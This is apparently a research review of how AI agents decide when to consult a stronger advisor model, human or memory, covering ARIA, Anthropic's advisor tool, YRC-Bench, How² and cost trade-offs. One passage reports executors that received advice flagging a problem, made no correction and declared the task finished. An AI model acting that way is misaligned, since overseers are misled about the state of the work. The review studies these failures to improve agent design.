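At the middle penalty per call, the trained policy got most of the benefit of nearly eight calls per task with about one. Random timing with a similar number of calls did 15 percentage points worse. But there were only 40 test tasks of each type, so that gap is 25 solved tasks against 19, and sampling error could move either figure by about 15 points. The trained policy also did better than random timing on the easier pick-and-place tasks. It succeeded 60% of the time with 1.6 calls per task, the same rate as with help at every step, while random timing reached 50% with 1.5 calls.

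The trained policy's advantage over random timing almost disappeared when the help was a search over actions instead of a better model. With 1.4 calls per task, the trained policy solved 18 of the 40 harder tasks and random timing solved 17. Good timing seems to matter most when the help is strong, which fits the earlier finding that timing weak help well brings little benefit.

The method also keeps only roughly to a budget. At the high price, the agent made 0.4 calls per task, as the program predicted, but at the low price it made 2.2 when the program had predicted 1.1. An operator with a firm limit would need to enforce it separately.

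More help did not always lead to more success, as the low-price result shows. Min and colleagues explain that frequent help took the Llama agent into situations unlike those in its training, where it produced invalid actions. They attribute about 75% of the failures at "r high" to this and under 5% at "r low", but the labels appear to be swapped. A high price discourages calls, and in their tables the agent made 0.4 calls at the high price and 2.2 at the low one. They also report that success on the training tasks was greatest at "r high", but their table lists 46% there and 60% at "r low". Swapping the labels in the text resolves both contradictions, so the 75% probably belongs to the agent that received the most help. An agent that will often take over from a stronger model needs practice in the situations where the stronger model leaves it, which is the problem DAgger addressed in imitation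 learning.

### When the expert is absent during training

Min and colleagues could call their helper many thousands of times while collecting data, which is impractical if the helper is a person or an expensive service. Danesh and colleagues built a benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), for the case where the agent never interacts with the expert before deployment. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the expert or the agent, called the novice, acts. The policy receives information about the situation and the novice's internal signals but not the expert's reasoning, and it can take control back from the expert at any time.

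The benchmark's 19 environments include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. Its novices and experts are mostly small neural networks or fixed programs rather than language models. The novice has mastered the training tasks and needs no help with them, but the test tasks are harder or unfamiliar. In one maze, for example, the novice trains on a 5 × 5 grid and then has to find a key and open a door on an 8 × 8 grid.

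A developer in this position can propose many rules for calling the expert but can't test them with the expert. Danesh and colleagues solve this by having the fully trained novice stand in for the expert on the training tasks, while a deliberately under-trained version stands in for the novice. For the robot tasks, the under-trained version learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The developer picks the rule that performs best in this setup and uses it with the real expert.

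The rehearsal led to a good choice of rule in most environments. A perfect test of each candidate rule brought little improvement, with two video games as notable exceptions. But these results exclude environments where the weakened novice couldn't be made to resemble the real one closely enough, and the rehearsal reportedly did badly in many of those. The rehearsal also requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the test tasks.

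Among 23 methods for deciding when to call the expert, tested by training or tuning more than 2,600 policies, none came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Calling the expert at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, was among the strongest methods. Rules based on the novice's action probabilities clearly beat a more elaborate detector of unfamiliar situations in 10 environments. Simple rules came close to the best known performance in three environments, including a maze with lava, where a fatal mistake is near exactly when the novice is unsure.

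To find out how much better a policy could do, Danesh and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the real expert available. Using such policies as the candidates improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In a robot packing task, even the weakest of them scored 0.83, against 0.73 for the best ordinary method. Danesh and colleagues conclude that threshold rules are too simple. The comparison supports this only in part, because the stronger policies were also trained with the expert and on the test tasks, while the others were not. Training with the expert may account for some of the gap.

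### Estimating what a call is worth before paying for it

An agent could instead estimate the worth of each call as it goes along. But the worth of advice depends on its content, which the agent sees only after asking. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) handles this by predicting the possible replies. Its agent is a small program that learns by trial and error to follow instructions in BabyAI, a grid world, and can ask a language model to suggest its next action.

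Before a call, the controller assigns a probability to each action the advisor might suggest and to the possibility of an unusable reply. For each reply, it works out what the agent would then do and how much reward would follow. It averages these rewards, then subtracts the expected reward without a call and a margin for error. The agent calls only if the result is at least the price of the call and budget remains.

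For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the advisor will suggest a better action worth an extra 0.2, and that any other reply would leave the agent's plan unchanged. The expected gain from asking is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the agent requires this gain to exceed the query cost by at least 0.04, it should ask only when the query cost is 0.08 or less.

The agent runs a separate check on a suggested action before accepting it, which is the "certificate" in the title. It keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each action's value, and it accepts a suggestion only if the suggestion's lower estimate is within a set tolerance of the highest upper estimate of any action. If the estimates are sound, an accepted action can't be worse than the best one by more than the tolerance. The prediction made before the call already accounts for suggestions that would fail this check.

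The full controller was tested with two real advisors, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, over 20 repetitions of 60 episodes. In one BabyAI task, GoToObj, the learner's average return was 0.093 without advice and 0.122 with the controller and the smaller advisor. The controller made 75 calls in total. Calling at nearly every step took about 3,400 calls and lowered the return to 0.056, because poor suggestions overrode a learner that was improving on its own. The larger advisor gave almost the same results. In the other task, GoToLocal, the controller did no better than the learner alone and still made about 60 calls.

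Those results could come from choosing good moments to call or simply from making few calls. Comparing the controller with two cruder policies, each given the same number of calls, helps separate these explanations. One called at random steps, and the controller beat it in only one of the four combinations of task and advisor. The other used up its calls early in each episode, and the controller never clearly beat it. The benefit therefore came from limiting the number of calls, with no good evidence that the controller chose better moments than a simple schedule.

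The idea works when the estimates of a call's value are accurate. In an artificial task where the true value of each call could be calculated, the controller closed 47% of the gap to an ideal advisor with 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 for an agent that always asked. With real advisors, the weak point seems to be estimating a call's value. Estimation error also limits the guarantee. The controller provably never makes a call worth less than its price, but the proof requires a large enough error margin. The margin that met this requirement was 2.14, so large that the agent never called. The successful runs used a margin of about 0.002, which the proof doesn't cover.

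Several other parts of the design have had little or no testing. The only test of learning about the environment from an advisor's reply was in an artificial task with known probabilities. The runs in two richer simulated worlds used an artificial advisor with a fixed reliability. A test of when to discard stored advice after a change in the environment was inconclusive because the agent had used almost all of its calls before the change. The paper describes two earlier methods for timing advice but does not run them, and it leaves a better way of setting the error margin to future work.

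The controller also doesn't plan how to use its budget. It weighs each call only against its price and ignores better uses the call might have later, so with a price below 0.1 it would use its only query on the room in the example with the toy. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their experiments hardly test it, because the controller used little more than one of the 60 calls allowed per episode. With a price of 0.2 it would save the query for the toy, but someone would first have to find that price, for instance with a search like Min and colleagues'.

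### Choosing the question as well as the moment

In all of these experiments, the agent decides when to get help but does not write a question. Deciding when to ask is harder for an agent that words its own questions, because the value of asking depends on what it would ask. Kim, Li and Lee (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning to Ask*, where they trained a small model that may send a larger one a single short query while solving a problem, subject to an average limit on spending. The model must already write good queries to learn when a query is valuable, but it needs examples of the moments when it will ask to learn to write them.

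Kim and colleagues avoid this circularity by starting with a cruder signal. They let the small model attempt each training problem 16 times without help, then reward it for asking only on problems it solved 12 times or fewer. Next, they train a separate model to write the queries, rewarding it only if the query makes sense by itself, the reply fits the budget and the final answer is right. Finally, they train the small model with the whole system in place. The first signal measures difficulty rather than the value of help, and it covers the whole problem, so the model has to work out by itself when to ask within a problem. Even so, the trained system was more accurate than existing ways of combining the two models for the same spending. Without training, small models often asked less on harder problems, and asking often made their answers worse.

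Simply capping the number of questions an agent may ask can save the user a lot of effort. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks in which a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. Without a cap, the agents averaged 2.84 questions per session. The paper counted each question as one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. Caps of one to three questions cut this burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. The reward figure includes whatever the agents could have earned without asking anything, so it overstates how much of the gain from asking they kept.

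Caps reduced the average cost more than subtler methods did, from 29.5 to 13.7 on a 100-point scale. Telling the agents to ask sparingly lowered it to 24.9. With a rule adapted from the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues, it was 30.7, slightly higher than with no rule. The caps also lowered average reward from 49.4 to 44.7.

A cap doesn't determine which questions the agent should keep, so an added review step has the same model check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the agent's findings. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it if the answer is already available. With the same caps, review cut the cost by a further 13% and lowered reward from 44.7 to 43.9, while adding about 1.8 model calls per session. Review without the record reduced both the reward and the judged value of the questions, so the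 benefit depended on the model having that record.

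## When should a cheaper model consult a stronger one?

A developer with a cheap model and an expensive one can divide work between them in several ways. A router reads the task and assigns all of it to one model before work begins. A cascade lets the cheap model finish, checks the answer, and passes the task to the expensive model if the answer looks wrong. In an executor-advisor system, the cheap model does the whole task and the expensive one advises it at certain points.

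A router chooses a model before work starts, so it can't react to a failed test or an unexpected file. A cascade has more evidence because it tries the cheap model first, but each escalated task incurs the cost of both attempts. If the cheap model costs a quarter as much per task as the expensive one, a cascade saves money over always using the expensive model only when it escalates fewer than three tasks in four, even if judging the answer is free. An advisor can step in halfway without discarding the executor's work, but the executor still has to carry out the advice.

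Two models can also take turns writing steps of the reasoning. This uses many tokens because the larger model has to read everything written so far each time it takes over. When Kim and colleagues measured one such method, the larger model read up to 39 tokens for every token it wrote. Anthropic's advisor also reads the whole transcript at every call. Kim and colleagues send their advisor only a short question, which uses fewer tokens but may leave out something the advisor needs.

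### Anthropic's advisor strategy

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced its advisor tool in April. An executor model (Sonnet or Haiku) works on the task and consults the stronger Opus when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make. Opus returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but never uses tools or writes anything for the user. This reverses a common arrangement in which a large model splits up the task and delegates the pieces to smaller models.

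On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming tasks in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with an Opus advisor than alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Adding an expensive model can reduce the total cost if good advice shortens the run. However, Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and the version with the advisor also followed a special coding prompt, so some of the saving may have come from these differences.

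The gain for Haiku 4.5 is larger and doesn't have this problem. An Opus advisor raised its score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, from 19.7% to 41.2%. Haiku with the advisor was still 29% below Sonnet's score, but it cost 85% less per task.

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that a newer pair, Sonnet 5 with the stronger Fable 5 as its advisor, came within 10% of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, at 63% of the price. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Sonnet 5 called Fable 5 about once per task. Yet Anthropic's guide generally recommends starting with the most capable model and adjusting its effort setting, because a capable model often needs fewer turns and can cost less per task. A developer considering an advisor should therefore also test the stronger model alone at low effort.

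The executor decides when to call, and Anthropic found that it tends to call too seldom on coding tasks. The company recommends calling first after a brief look at the files and, on difficult tasks, again once the work is done and the test results are in. It also tested a reminder, sent before the second turn if the executor had not yet called. This raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's. An advisor has little to work with before the executor has gathered any evidence, and in workloads where the first call normally came at turn 7 or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

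A stricter instruction made Haiku consult the stronger model before it changed any files. This raised success on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark by about 4 points. The best time to consult evidently depends on both the model and the kind of work, which is a reason to learn the timing from results.

### A controller that learns when to consult

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, built ARIA, a separate controller that decides when the cheaper model (the executor) gets advice from the stronger one (the advisor), without changing either model. ARIA uses only observable events and ignores the executor's confidence, because models assess their own work poorly. The experiments used Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort as the executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort as the advisor. Both worked within Magentic-One,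 a framework in which an orchestrating model decides which agent acts next and what it should do.

ARIA decides whether to consult the advisor at three kinds of points: before the executor's next instruction, when progress has stalled and the system is about to replan, and just before the system delivers its result. If consulted, the advisor reads the task and the full transcript and recommends next steps, which the orchestrating model adds to the next instruction or the new plan. If the advisor finds at delivery that the work is off track, the executor gets one more round of revision.

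To compare situations across tasks, ARIA summarises each run by three facts:

- Its position is the first contact point, one of the next two, a later one, or delivery.
- The latest executed step shows an error or no error, or the executor hasn't run anything yet.
- The executor has or hasn't received advice earlier in the run.

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. The summary is crude because a program that runs without an error may still solve the wrong problem, and ARIA can't detect this.

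The controller tries to maximise the return

G = Y − κN,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, and κ is the price of each one. Sowietzki and colleagues calculate κ as λ × c/Δ. Here c is the average cost of a consultation, Δ is the average cost per run of consulting at every contact point, and λ is the price, in solved tasks, that they choose to put on Δ. On the programming benchmark, c was $0.049 and Δ was $0.166, so with λ = 0.1 each call cost about 0.03 of a solved task. A successful run with two calls scores 1 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.94.

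ARIA learns by the Monte Carlo method, completing whole runs and averaging their results. For each state, it keeps one average for consulting and another for not consulting. Each average uses the final outcome minus the price of the calls from that point on. If runs in which ARIA consulted at delivery averaged 0.60 and runs in which it didn't averaged 0.45, it will consult at delivery. To keep gathering evidence on both options, it chooses randomly 40% of the time at first and 10% after 110 runs. A controller for the programming tasks trained on about 150 runs.

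After training, ARIA always takes the option with the higher average and makes no call in states it has never seen. A cap of four calls per run applies throughout. Because the state doesn't include the number of calls left, ARIA can't explicitly ration its calls as a planner that tracks this number can.

### What the consultations bought

Sowietzki and colleagues tested ARIA on 50 repairs to real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), 50 command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and 40 customer service tasks for a telecoms company (τ²-bench). The table gives average success over three runs and the model fees for one pass through each test set.

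| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Orchestrating model decides when to consult | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Consult at random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Consult by fixed rules | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Consult at every contact point, up to four calls | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
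| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Router (RouteLLM) | 30.0%, $25.03 | 28.0%, $21.66 | 88.3%, $9.61 |
| Cascade (AutoMix) | 52.0%, $59.68 | 22.0%, $16.51 | 97.5%, $24.98 |
| Advisor alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

On SWE-bench, ARIA solved 48% of tasks, closing 68% of the gap between the two models at 48% of the stronger model's cost. Giving a random 68% of the tasks to the stronger model would achieve the same success rate but cost about $35. The router did worse than a random split of the same cost, which would solve about 35% of tasks. The cascade escalated 107 of its 150 runs and cost more than using the stronger model alone. ARIA closed 44% of the gap on Terminal-Bench and 81% on τ²-bench.

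Whether ARIA is a good bargain depends on what a solved task is worth. On SWE-bench, the executor alone solved 9 of 50 tasks, ARIA solved 24, and the stronger model solved 31. The 15 tasks ARIA added to the executor's total cost about $0.71 each, and the seven more that the stronger model solved cost $3.40 each. If a solved task is worth more than $3.40 to the user, the stronger model alone is the better choice. That threshold is about $4.30 on Terminal-Bench and $7.40 on τ²-bench. Fixing a software bug is often worth far more than that, so ARIA makes most sense when there are many tasks that are each worth little, or when access to the stronger model is limited. The experiment didn't test the stronger model at low effort, which might have narrowed ARIA's advantage further.

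### The same number of calls at different moments

Sowietzki and colleagues compared methods that made about the same number of calls, to separate the effect of timing from that of extra advice. On SWE-bench, random timing used 2.53 calls per run and solved 28.0% of the tasks. Fixed rules, based on Anthropic's recommendations to consult early, late and when stuck, used 2.75 calls and solved 41.3%. ARIA used 2.78 calls and solved 48.0%.

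The 20-point gap between ARIA and random timing is good evidence that timing matters on these tasks. ARIA's lead over the fixed rules is only about three tasks in 50, and each method's success rate had a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are more varied, ARIA and the fixed rules solved the same number of tasks. On τ²-bench, ARIA beat both random timing and the fixed rules, although random timing made 12% fewer calls.

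ARIA made 53.5% of its SWE-bench calls just before delivery, but 82.2% of its τ²-bench calls in the middle of the run, after the first three contact points and before delivery. The SWE-bench calls may have come late because 86% of the executor's failed runs, when it worked alone, were mainly failures to check the work properly, which a review before delivery can catch.

ARIA's random choices during training also made it possible to estimate the value of help in each state directly. When the executor reached delivery on SWE-bench with no error and no earlier advice, consulting raised its chance of success by an estimated 0.54, though the 95% interval is wide (0.15 to 0.85). If the executor had already received advice, consulting again at that point added about 0.24.

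The importance of the final check also helps explain why consulting at every opportunity did badly. ARIA's runs on SWE-bench averaged about 5.7 contact points, so an agent that asked at each one would often have used up its four calls before delivery. Raising the cap to ten increased success with constant consultation from 34.0% to 54.7%, above ARIA's 48.0%, at a cost of $27.81. Part of ARIA's advantage on SWE-bench therefore depended on the four-call cap. On τ²-bench, the same change lowered success and added $5.04 to the cost.

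ARIA trained three controllers per benchmark, and they often disagreed about when to consult. Their most consistent choice, made by eight of the nine, was to consult at delivery when there was no error and the executor had already received advice. A developer can adopt that rule without training anything. The finer distinctions in ARIA's tables are less certain, especially for other models, because the experiment covered only one executor and one advisor.

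### Leaving the decision to the model

In another condition, the orchestrating model could consult the advisor at any point. It did so only 0.41 times per run on SWE-bench, 0.61 times on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 times on τ²-bench. Its requests also tended to come late. On τ²-bench, 76% came in the final third of the run, compared with 7% of ARIA's.

Those few calls were still useful. On SWE-bench, the orchestrating model solved 29.3% of tasks, slightly more than were solved with six times as many calls made at random times. So its main fault was asking too rarely, which matches Anthropic's experience on coding tasks. The per-call comparison is rough because the advisor joined the run differently in this condition.

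Instructing every model to ask more would not be a general solution, because *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* found that models can ask too often.

### Setting the price of a call

ARIA's developer controls the number of calls through λ. Sowietzki and colleagues tried two higher prices on SWE-bench:

| Price λ | Calls per run | Success | Cost of the test set |
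|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.35 saved $3.31 but lost seven solved tasks, or about $0.47 saved per task lost. Few users would accept that trade. If money is the only cost of a call, λ solved tasks are worth Δ, or $0.166, so each choice of λ implies a dollar value for a solved task. That value is $1.66 at λ = 0.10 and $0.48 at λ = 0.35. A user who values a solved task at $20 should set λ near 0.008, which puts almost no penalty on a call.

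The policies for higher prices were calculated from existing runs at λ = 0.10. Controllers trained at those prices might have used their fewer calls better.

### Advice that the executor doesn't use

Well-timed advice doesn't help if the executor ignores it. In 58% of the SWE-bench runs that ARIA failed, the main fault was that the executor received relevant advice and didn't act on it. The share was 16% with random timing, 47% with the fixed rules and 71% with constant consultation under the ten-call cap. Checking failures accounted for 86% of failed runs with the executor alone and 34% with ARIA.

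A language model from the same family as the advisor assigned these labels, and a human reviewer agreed with them on 35 of 40 runs overall but only 7 of 10 for ARIA. The reviewer also looked at runs where the advisor's last message had flagged a problem. In every one, the executor received the advice, made no correction, and declared the task finished.

The 58% doesn't measure how much better use of advice would raise the success rate. If all those runs had succeeded, the system would have solved about 78% of the tasks, well above the 62.0% that the advisor achieved alone, so some of the advice must have been wrong, incomplete or too hard for the executor to carry out. The share was also much lower on τ²-bench, where the executor ignored advice in fewer than 7% of cases.

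Ignoring advice was never the main fault in the failed runs where the orchestrating model chose when to consult. A model may be more willing to use advice it has requested, but this one also had little advice to ignore, since it averaged only 0.41 calls per run.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar problem in small agents after one of their tool calls failed. Leaving the failed call and its error message in the transcript made all six models more likely to write the same call again. When they always chose the most probable next token, they repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's text remaining in the transcript, which outweighed whatever the models learned from the error message. An executor's faulty plan also stays in its transcript beside the advisor's correction, so the same mechanism could make advice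 less effective, although the study didn't test this.

Anthropic tries to address the problem with a suggested prompt that instructs the executor to give the advice serious weight and not to treat a passing test of its own as proof that the advisor is wrong. If the executor has found evidence against the advice, it should call again and ask the advisor to resolve the conflict. Following every suggestion would be risky because some may be bad. In grid-world experiments by Shihab and colleagues, a learner that received constant advice from a weak model did worse than one that received none.

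### Training the executor

A developer who can change the executor's weights can train it to ask an advisor for help and use the answer. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter executor, to consult a 35-billion-parameter advisor on mathematics and programming problems. Before training, small models often worded their questions badly. One that had to find a class's average test score asked the advisor for the total without giving it any of the scores.

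The first of the three training stages rewards the executor for asking for help with problems it often fails alone, and the second trains a separate model to write the questions. The first stage's labels reflect only difficulty, so the executor is also rewarded for asking about problems that the stronger model can't solve either.

The third stage trains the executor with different rewards before and after it asks for help. Before it asks, the reward depends mostly on whether asking was right according to the label, with a weight of only 0.2 on the final answer. Afterward, only the answer's correctness counts. If correctness were the only reward throughout, the executor could learn to ask on almost every problem.

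After training, the executor asked for help on about 20% of the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and on 85% of those from the much harder AIME competition. Across individual mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and asking rose from −0.32 before training to 0.75 after it. The executor also learned to ask earlier on harder mathematics problems, while in programming it usually wrote a complete program before consulting. The programming pattern resembles ARIA's preference for a check before delivery.

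The third stage hardly changed accuracy in mathematics, but the executor asked 35–40% less often on the easier problems and only about 3% less often on the hardest. In programming, accuracy rose substantially. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reply to a mathematics question is often close to the final answer, whereas the executor still has to turn advice about an algorithm into a working program. Training an executor to use advice may therefore help most when it still has much work to do after receiving the advice.

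In a programming test where most problems contained planted passwords and similar secrets, the small model solved 10.0% of problems alone and 34.8% when it could consult a larger model, which solved 40.4% alone. Consulting the larger model cost 16% as much in fees as having it do all the work, excluding the cost of running the small model. On the problems without secrets, the small model solved 28.2% alone and 42.3% with help, while the larger model solved 52.3%, so consulting closed 59% of the gap. The small model's short questions also limited leaks, exposing a secret in 5.6% of runs, and in only 0.1% when its training also penalised leaks.

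The saving comes mainly from short questions and replies. When Kim and colleagues counted calls to the larger model instead of its tokens, their method no longer consistently beat routers and cascades.

### Training for long tasks

Kim and colleagues allowed one question per problem. Other researchers have trained executors for longer tasks, where the agent may consult several times. In *SWE-Protégé* (2026), Kon, Pradeep and colleagues trained a small software-engineering model to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the guidance, which covers both difficulties that ARIA revealed. But, as Kim and colleagues point out, the training penalises every run in which the model never consults the expert. This discourages under-asking but also makes the model ask even when it could finish alone.

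*Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) trained agents to word questions safely but set no training target for when to ask, and the training had little effect on timing. The intervention rate rose only from 4.8% to 7.4%, and the median step at which agents asked a question, whether a first or later one, moved from 38 to 39.

*Sibyl* (2026) first trains the small agent without access to the stronger model, because a weak agent can raise its success by asking all the time. It then continues a run twice from the same point, once with the agent working alone and once with a single step of help. The points where the two continuations differ decisively become the first examples of when to consult. This takes more runs than labelling whole problems by difficulty, but comes much closer to measuring the value of help. In the last stage, the agent learns both when to consult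 and how to do more of the work itself.

### A separate controller or a trained executor

A controller such as ARIA works even with models that the developer can reach only through a provider's interface. It is also cheap to train, at roughly $66 for 150 runs if each costs the test set's average of about $0.44. Anyone can see from the resulting table when the system will consult. But a controller can only grant or withhold advice, so it can't improve the executor's questions or make the executor act on the reply.

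Training the executor can do both, but it costs much more up front. Kim and colleagues used about 17,000 mathematics problems and eight high-end graphics processors, and updated every weight of two models. Their executor generally kept substantial gains with advisors it hadn't trained with, although performance could fall sharply when an advisor reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning and the system withheld the unfinished part. ARIA learned different timing for each benchmark, so a new kind of task probably needs a new controller.

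No study compares the two approaches on the same tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues compared ARIA only with methods that leave the models unchanged, and Kim and colleagues tested single problems instead of long agent runs. Still, the way an executor fails suggests where to start. If it rarely asks or asks at the wrong time, a controller or a fixed rule for a final check is the cheaper remedy. If it receives sound advice but submits its original work anyway, better timing won't help, and the developer has to change the executor or how it handles advice.

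## Can remembered or learned answers replace repeated questions?

Agents often need the same answer many times, but the methods so far treat each question as if it will come up only once. An agent that keeps the answer can avoid asking again. It can write the answer to a memory, a store of text that it searches in later tasks. A developer can also train the answer into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

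If the agent finds a usable answer in memory (a cache hit), it doesn't need to query the teacher. If it doesn't find one (a cache miss), the agent asks the teacher. Reusing answers saves queries but can lower the chance of success, because an answer that suited one task may not suit the next.

### A memory for how-to questions

Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025) measured this trade-off in *How²* with an agent that asks how to make items in Plancraft, a simulation of crafting in the video game Minecraft. The agent has an inventory with slots numbered I1 to I36 and a 3 × 3 crafting grid with squares A1 to C3. It crafts an item by placing the right ingredients in the right pattern on the grid. It can move items, smelt them in a furnace or declare the task impossible, which is correct in 100 of the 570 episodes.

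The agent, built on the Llama 3.3 70B model, decides for itself when to look up a recipe. A look-up in the full How² system works as follows:

1. The agent searches the memory for the name of an item. Only an exact match of the text counts, so a search for "oak plank" would miss an answer under "oak planks".
2. If the memory holds any entries under that name, the model checks whether each one applies to the current goal and inventory. The agent receives those that do.
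3. If no entry applies, the model writes a how-to question and sends it to the teacher.
4. The teacher answers.
5. The model rewrites the answer without the details of the current situation. For example, it replaces "slot I12" with the name of the item in that slot.
6. It stores the new version under the original name and several tags, such as the names of related items, and passes it to the agent.

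The tags let an agent use an answer about one item to help with another. For example, an explanation of how to make a glass bottle also covers how to make glass, so it may help an agent that only needs glass.

Dagan and colleagues compared four teachers that differ in how specific their answers are. Asked how to make a glass bottle, they reply roughly as follows:

- **Exact moves:** smelt three sand from slot I3 into I16, move one glass from I16 to each of A1, A3 and B2, and move the bottles to I1.
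- **General moves:** smelt the sand, move glass to A1, A3 and B2, and move the result to a free slot.
- **Grouped moves:** the same general moves under two subgoals, smelting the glass and crafting the bottle.
- **General description:** smelt sand to get three glass, then arrange the glass in a small V shape.

A planning program works out every solution. Templates turn each solution into the first three kinds of answer, and a language model writes the general description.

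### What the stored answers saved

In the main test of reuse, the 570 episodes had only 107 distinct targets, so each target came up 5.3 times on average, with a different inventory each time. The table gives averages over the four teachers:

| Method | Success | Queries per episode | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask, store nothing | 0.54 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
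| Memory only | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Memory with rewriting | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Full How² (rewriting and relevance check) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

"Always ask" means every look-up goes to the teacher. The intervention rate is still below 1 because the agent made no look-up in 8% of episodes.

An agent with a perfect memory that shared nothing between targets would have to ask about each target once, in 107 of the 570 episodes, so its intervention rate would be at least about 0.19. The rate could be lower if an answer about one target also worked for another. The simple memory came fairly close to 0.19, at 0.26. Full How² has a much higher rate because the relevance check rejects many stored answers and sends the agent back to the teacher.

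A lower intervention rate is useful only if the reused answers work. The simple memory cut the rate from 0.92 to 0.26, but success fell from 0.54 to 0.40. Success was higher, at 0.47, in a second test with 347 distinct targets, where fewer tasks repeated and the agent received more fresh answers. When tasks repeat often, a memory saves more queries, but a poor answer can also cause more failures because it is reused more.

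An agent also can't reliably tell from a stored recipe whether a task is possible, because the recipe may be correct even when the current inventory lacks an ingredient. The F1 score for recognising impossible tasks, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 when the agent always asked, 0.61 with the simple memory and 0.78 with full How².

### How specific should a stored answer be?

The most useful answer for the current task was the least useful one to store:

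| Teacher's answer | Always ask | Memory only | Memory with rewriting | Full How² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact moves | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| General moves | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Grouped moves | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| General description | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Exact moves fall from 0.58 to 0.32 when reused because they depend on where items are. In the next episode, the sand may be in I9 instead of I3, so a plan that starts from I3 picks up the wrong item or nothing. The agent often gave up, and its rate of wrongly declaring a task impossible rose from 4% with fresh exact moves to 42% with reused ones.

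With the relevance check alone, exact moves kept their success rate of 0.58, but the intervention rate was 0.89, barely lower than without a memory, because almost no stored plan fitted the new inventory and the agent had to ask again. The rewriting step makes stored plans reusable. Without the check, it raised success on exact moves from 0.32 to 0.44, but it did little for general moves, and success on grouped moves was slightly lower with it.

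Both steps helped with the general description. Rewriting can turn "a small V shape" into grid squares once, and later tasks can reuse the result. With this teacher, full How² succeeded slightly more often than always asking (0.53 against 0.51), although a gap this small could be due to chance.

Exact moves are useful when the agent is already struggling. When it took three or more actions before its first look-up, every kind of answer except exact moves was associated with lower success than having no teacher. A good system would therefore give the agent exact instructions for the current task and store a general version for later ones.

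### The price at which reuse pays

None of these methods is best at every query cost. In the basic objective, two methods tie when the difference in their success rates equals the query cost times the difference in their queries. Always asking and full How² therefore tie at

(0.54 − 0.50) / (1.58 − 0.62) ≈ 0.04.

If a query costs less than about 0.04 of a solved task, the agent should always ask. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these ranges:

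| Cost of one query, in solved tasks | Best method |
|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Always ask |
| 0.04 to 0.19 | Full How² |
| 0.19 to 0.77 | Memory with rewriting |
| Above 0.77 | No teacher |

For a task worth $20, the boundaries are about $0.80, $3.75 and $15. The simple memory is never the best choice, because rewriting raises success by 0.04 for 0.01 extra queries. A memory with the relevance check but no rewriting scored 0.52 with 1.06 queries. It is best only in a narrow range around the first boundary, where its advantage is at most 0.002 of a solved task.

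Storing answers makes it worthwhile to ask a teacher even when each query is much more of a burden. An agent that always asks does better than one with no teacher only if the burden of a query is less than the value of about 0.21 of a solved task (0.33/1.58). With memory and rewriting, the limit is 0.77, because one query can help with several tasks.

The query costs at which the best option changes depend on the teacher, the model and how often tasks repeat. If the teacher gives exact moves, always asking is best up to a query cost of 0.08 instead of 0.04. If it gives general descriptions, full How² is better than always asking even when queries are free. In the test with less repetition, having no teacher becomes the best option at a query cost of 0.43. When Dagan and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen 3 32B, full How² and always asking both succeeded in 46% of tasks, but full How² used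 0.30 queries per episode instead of 0.52.

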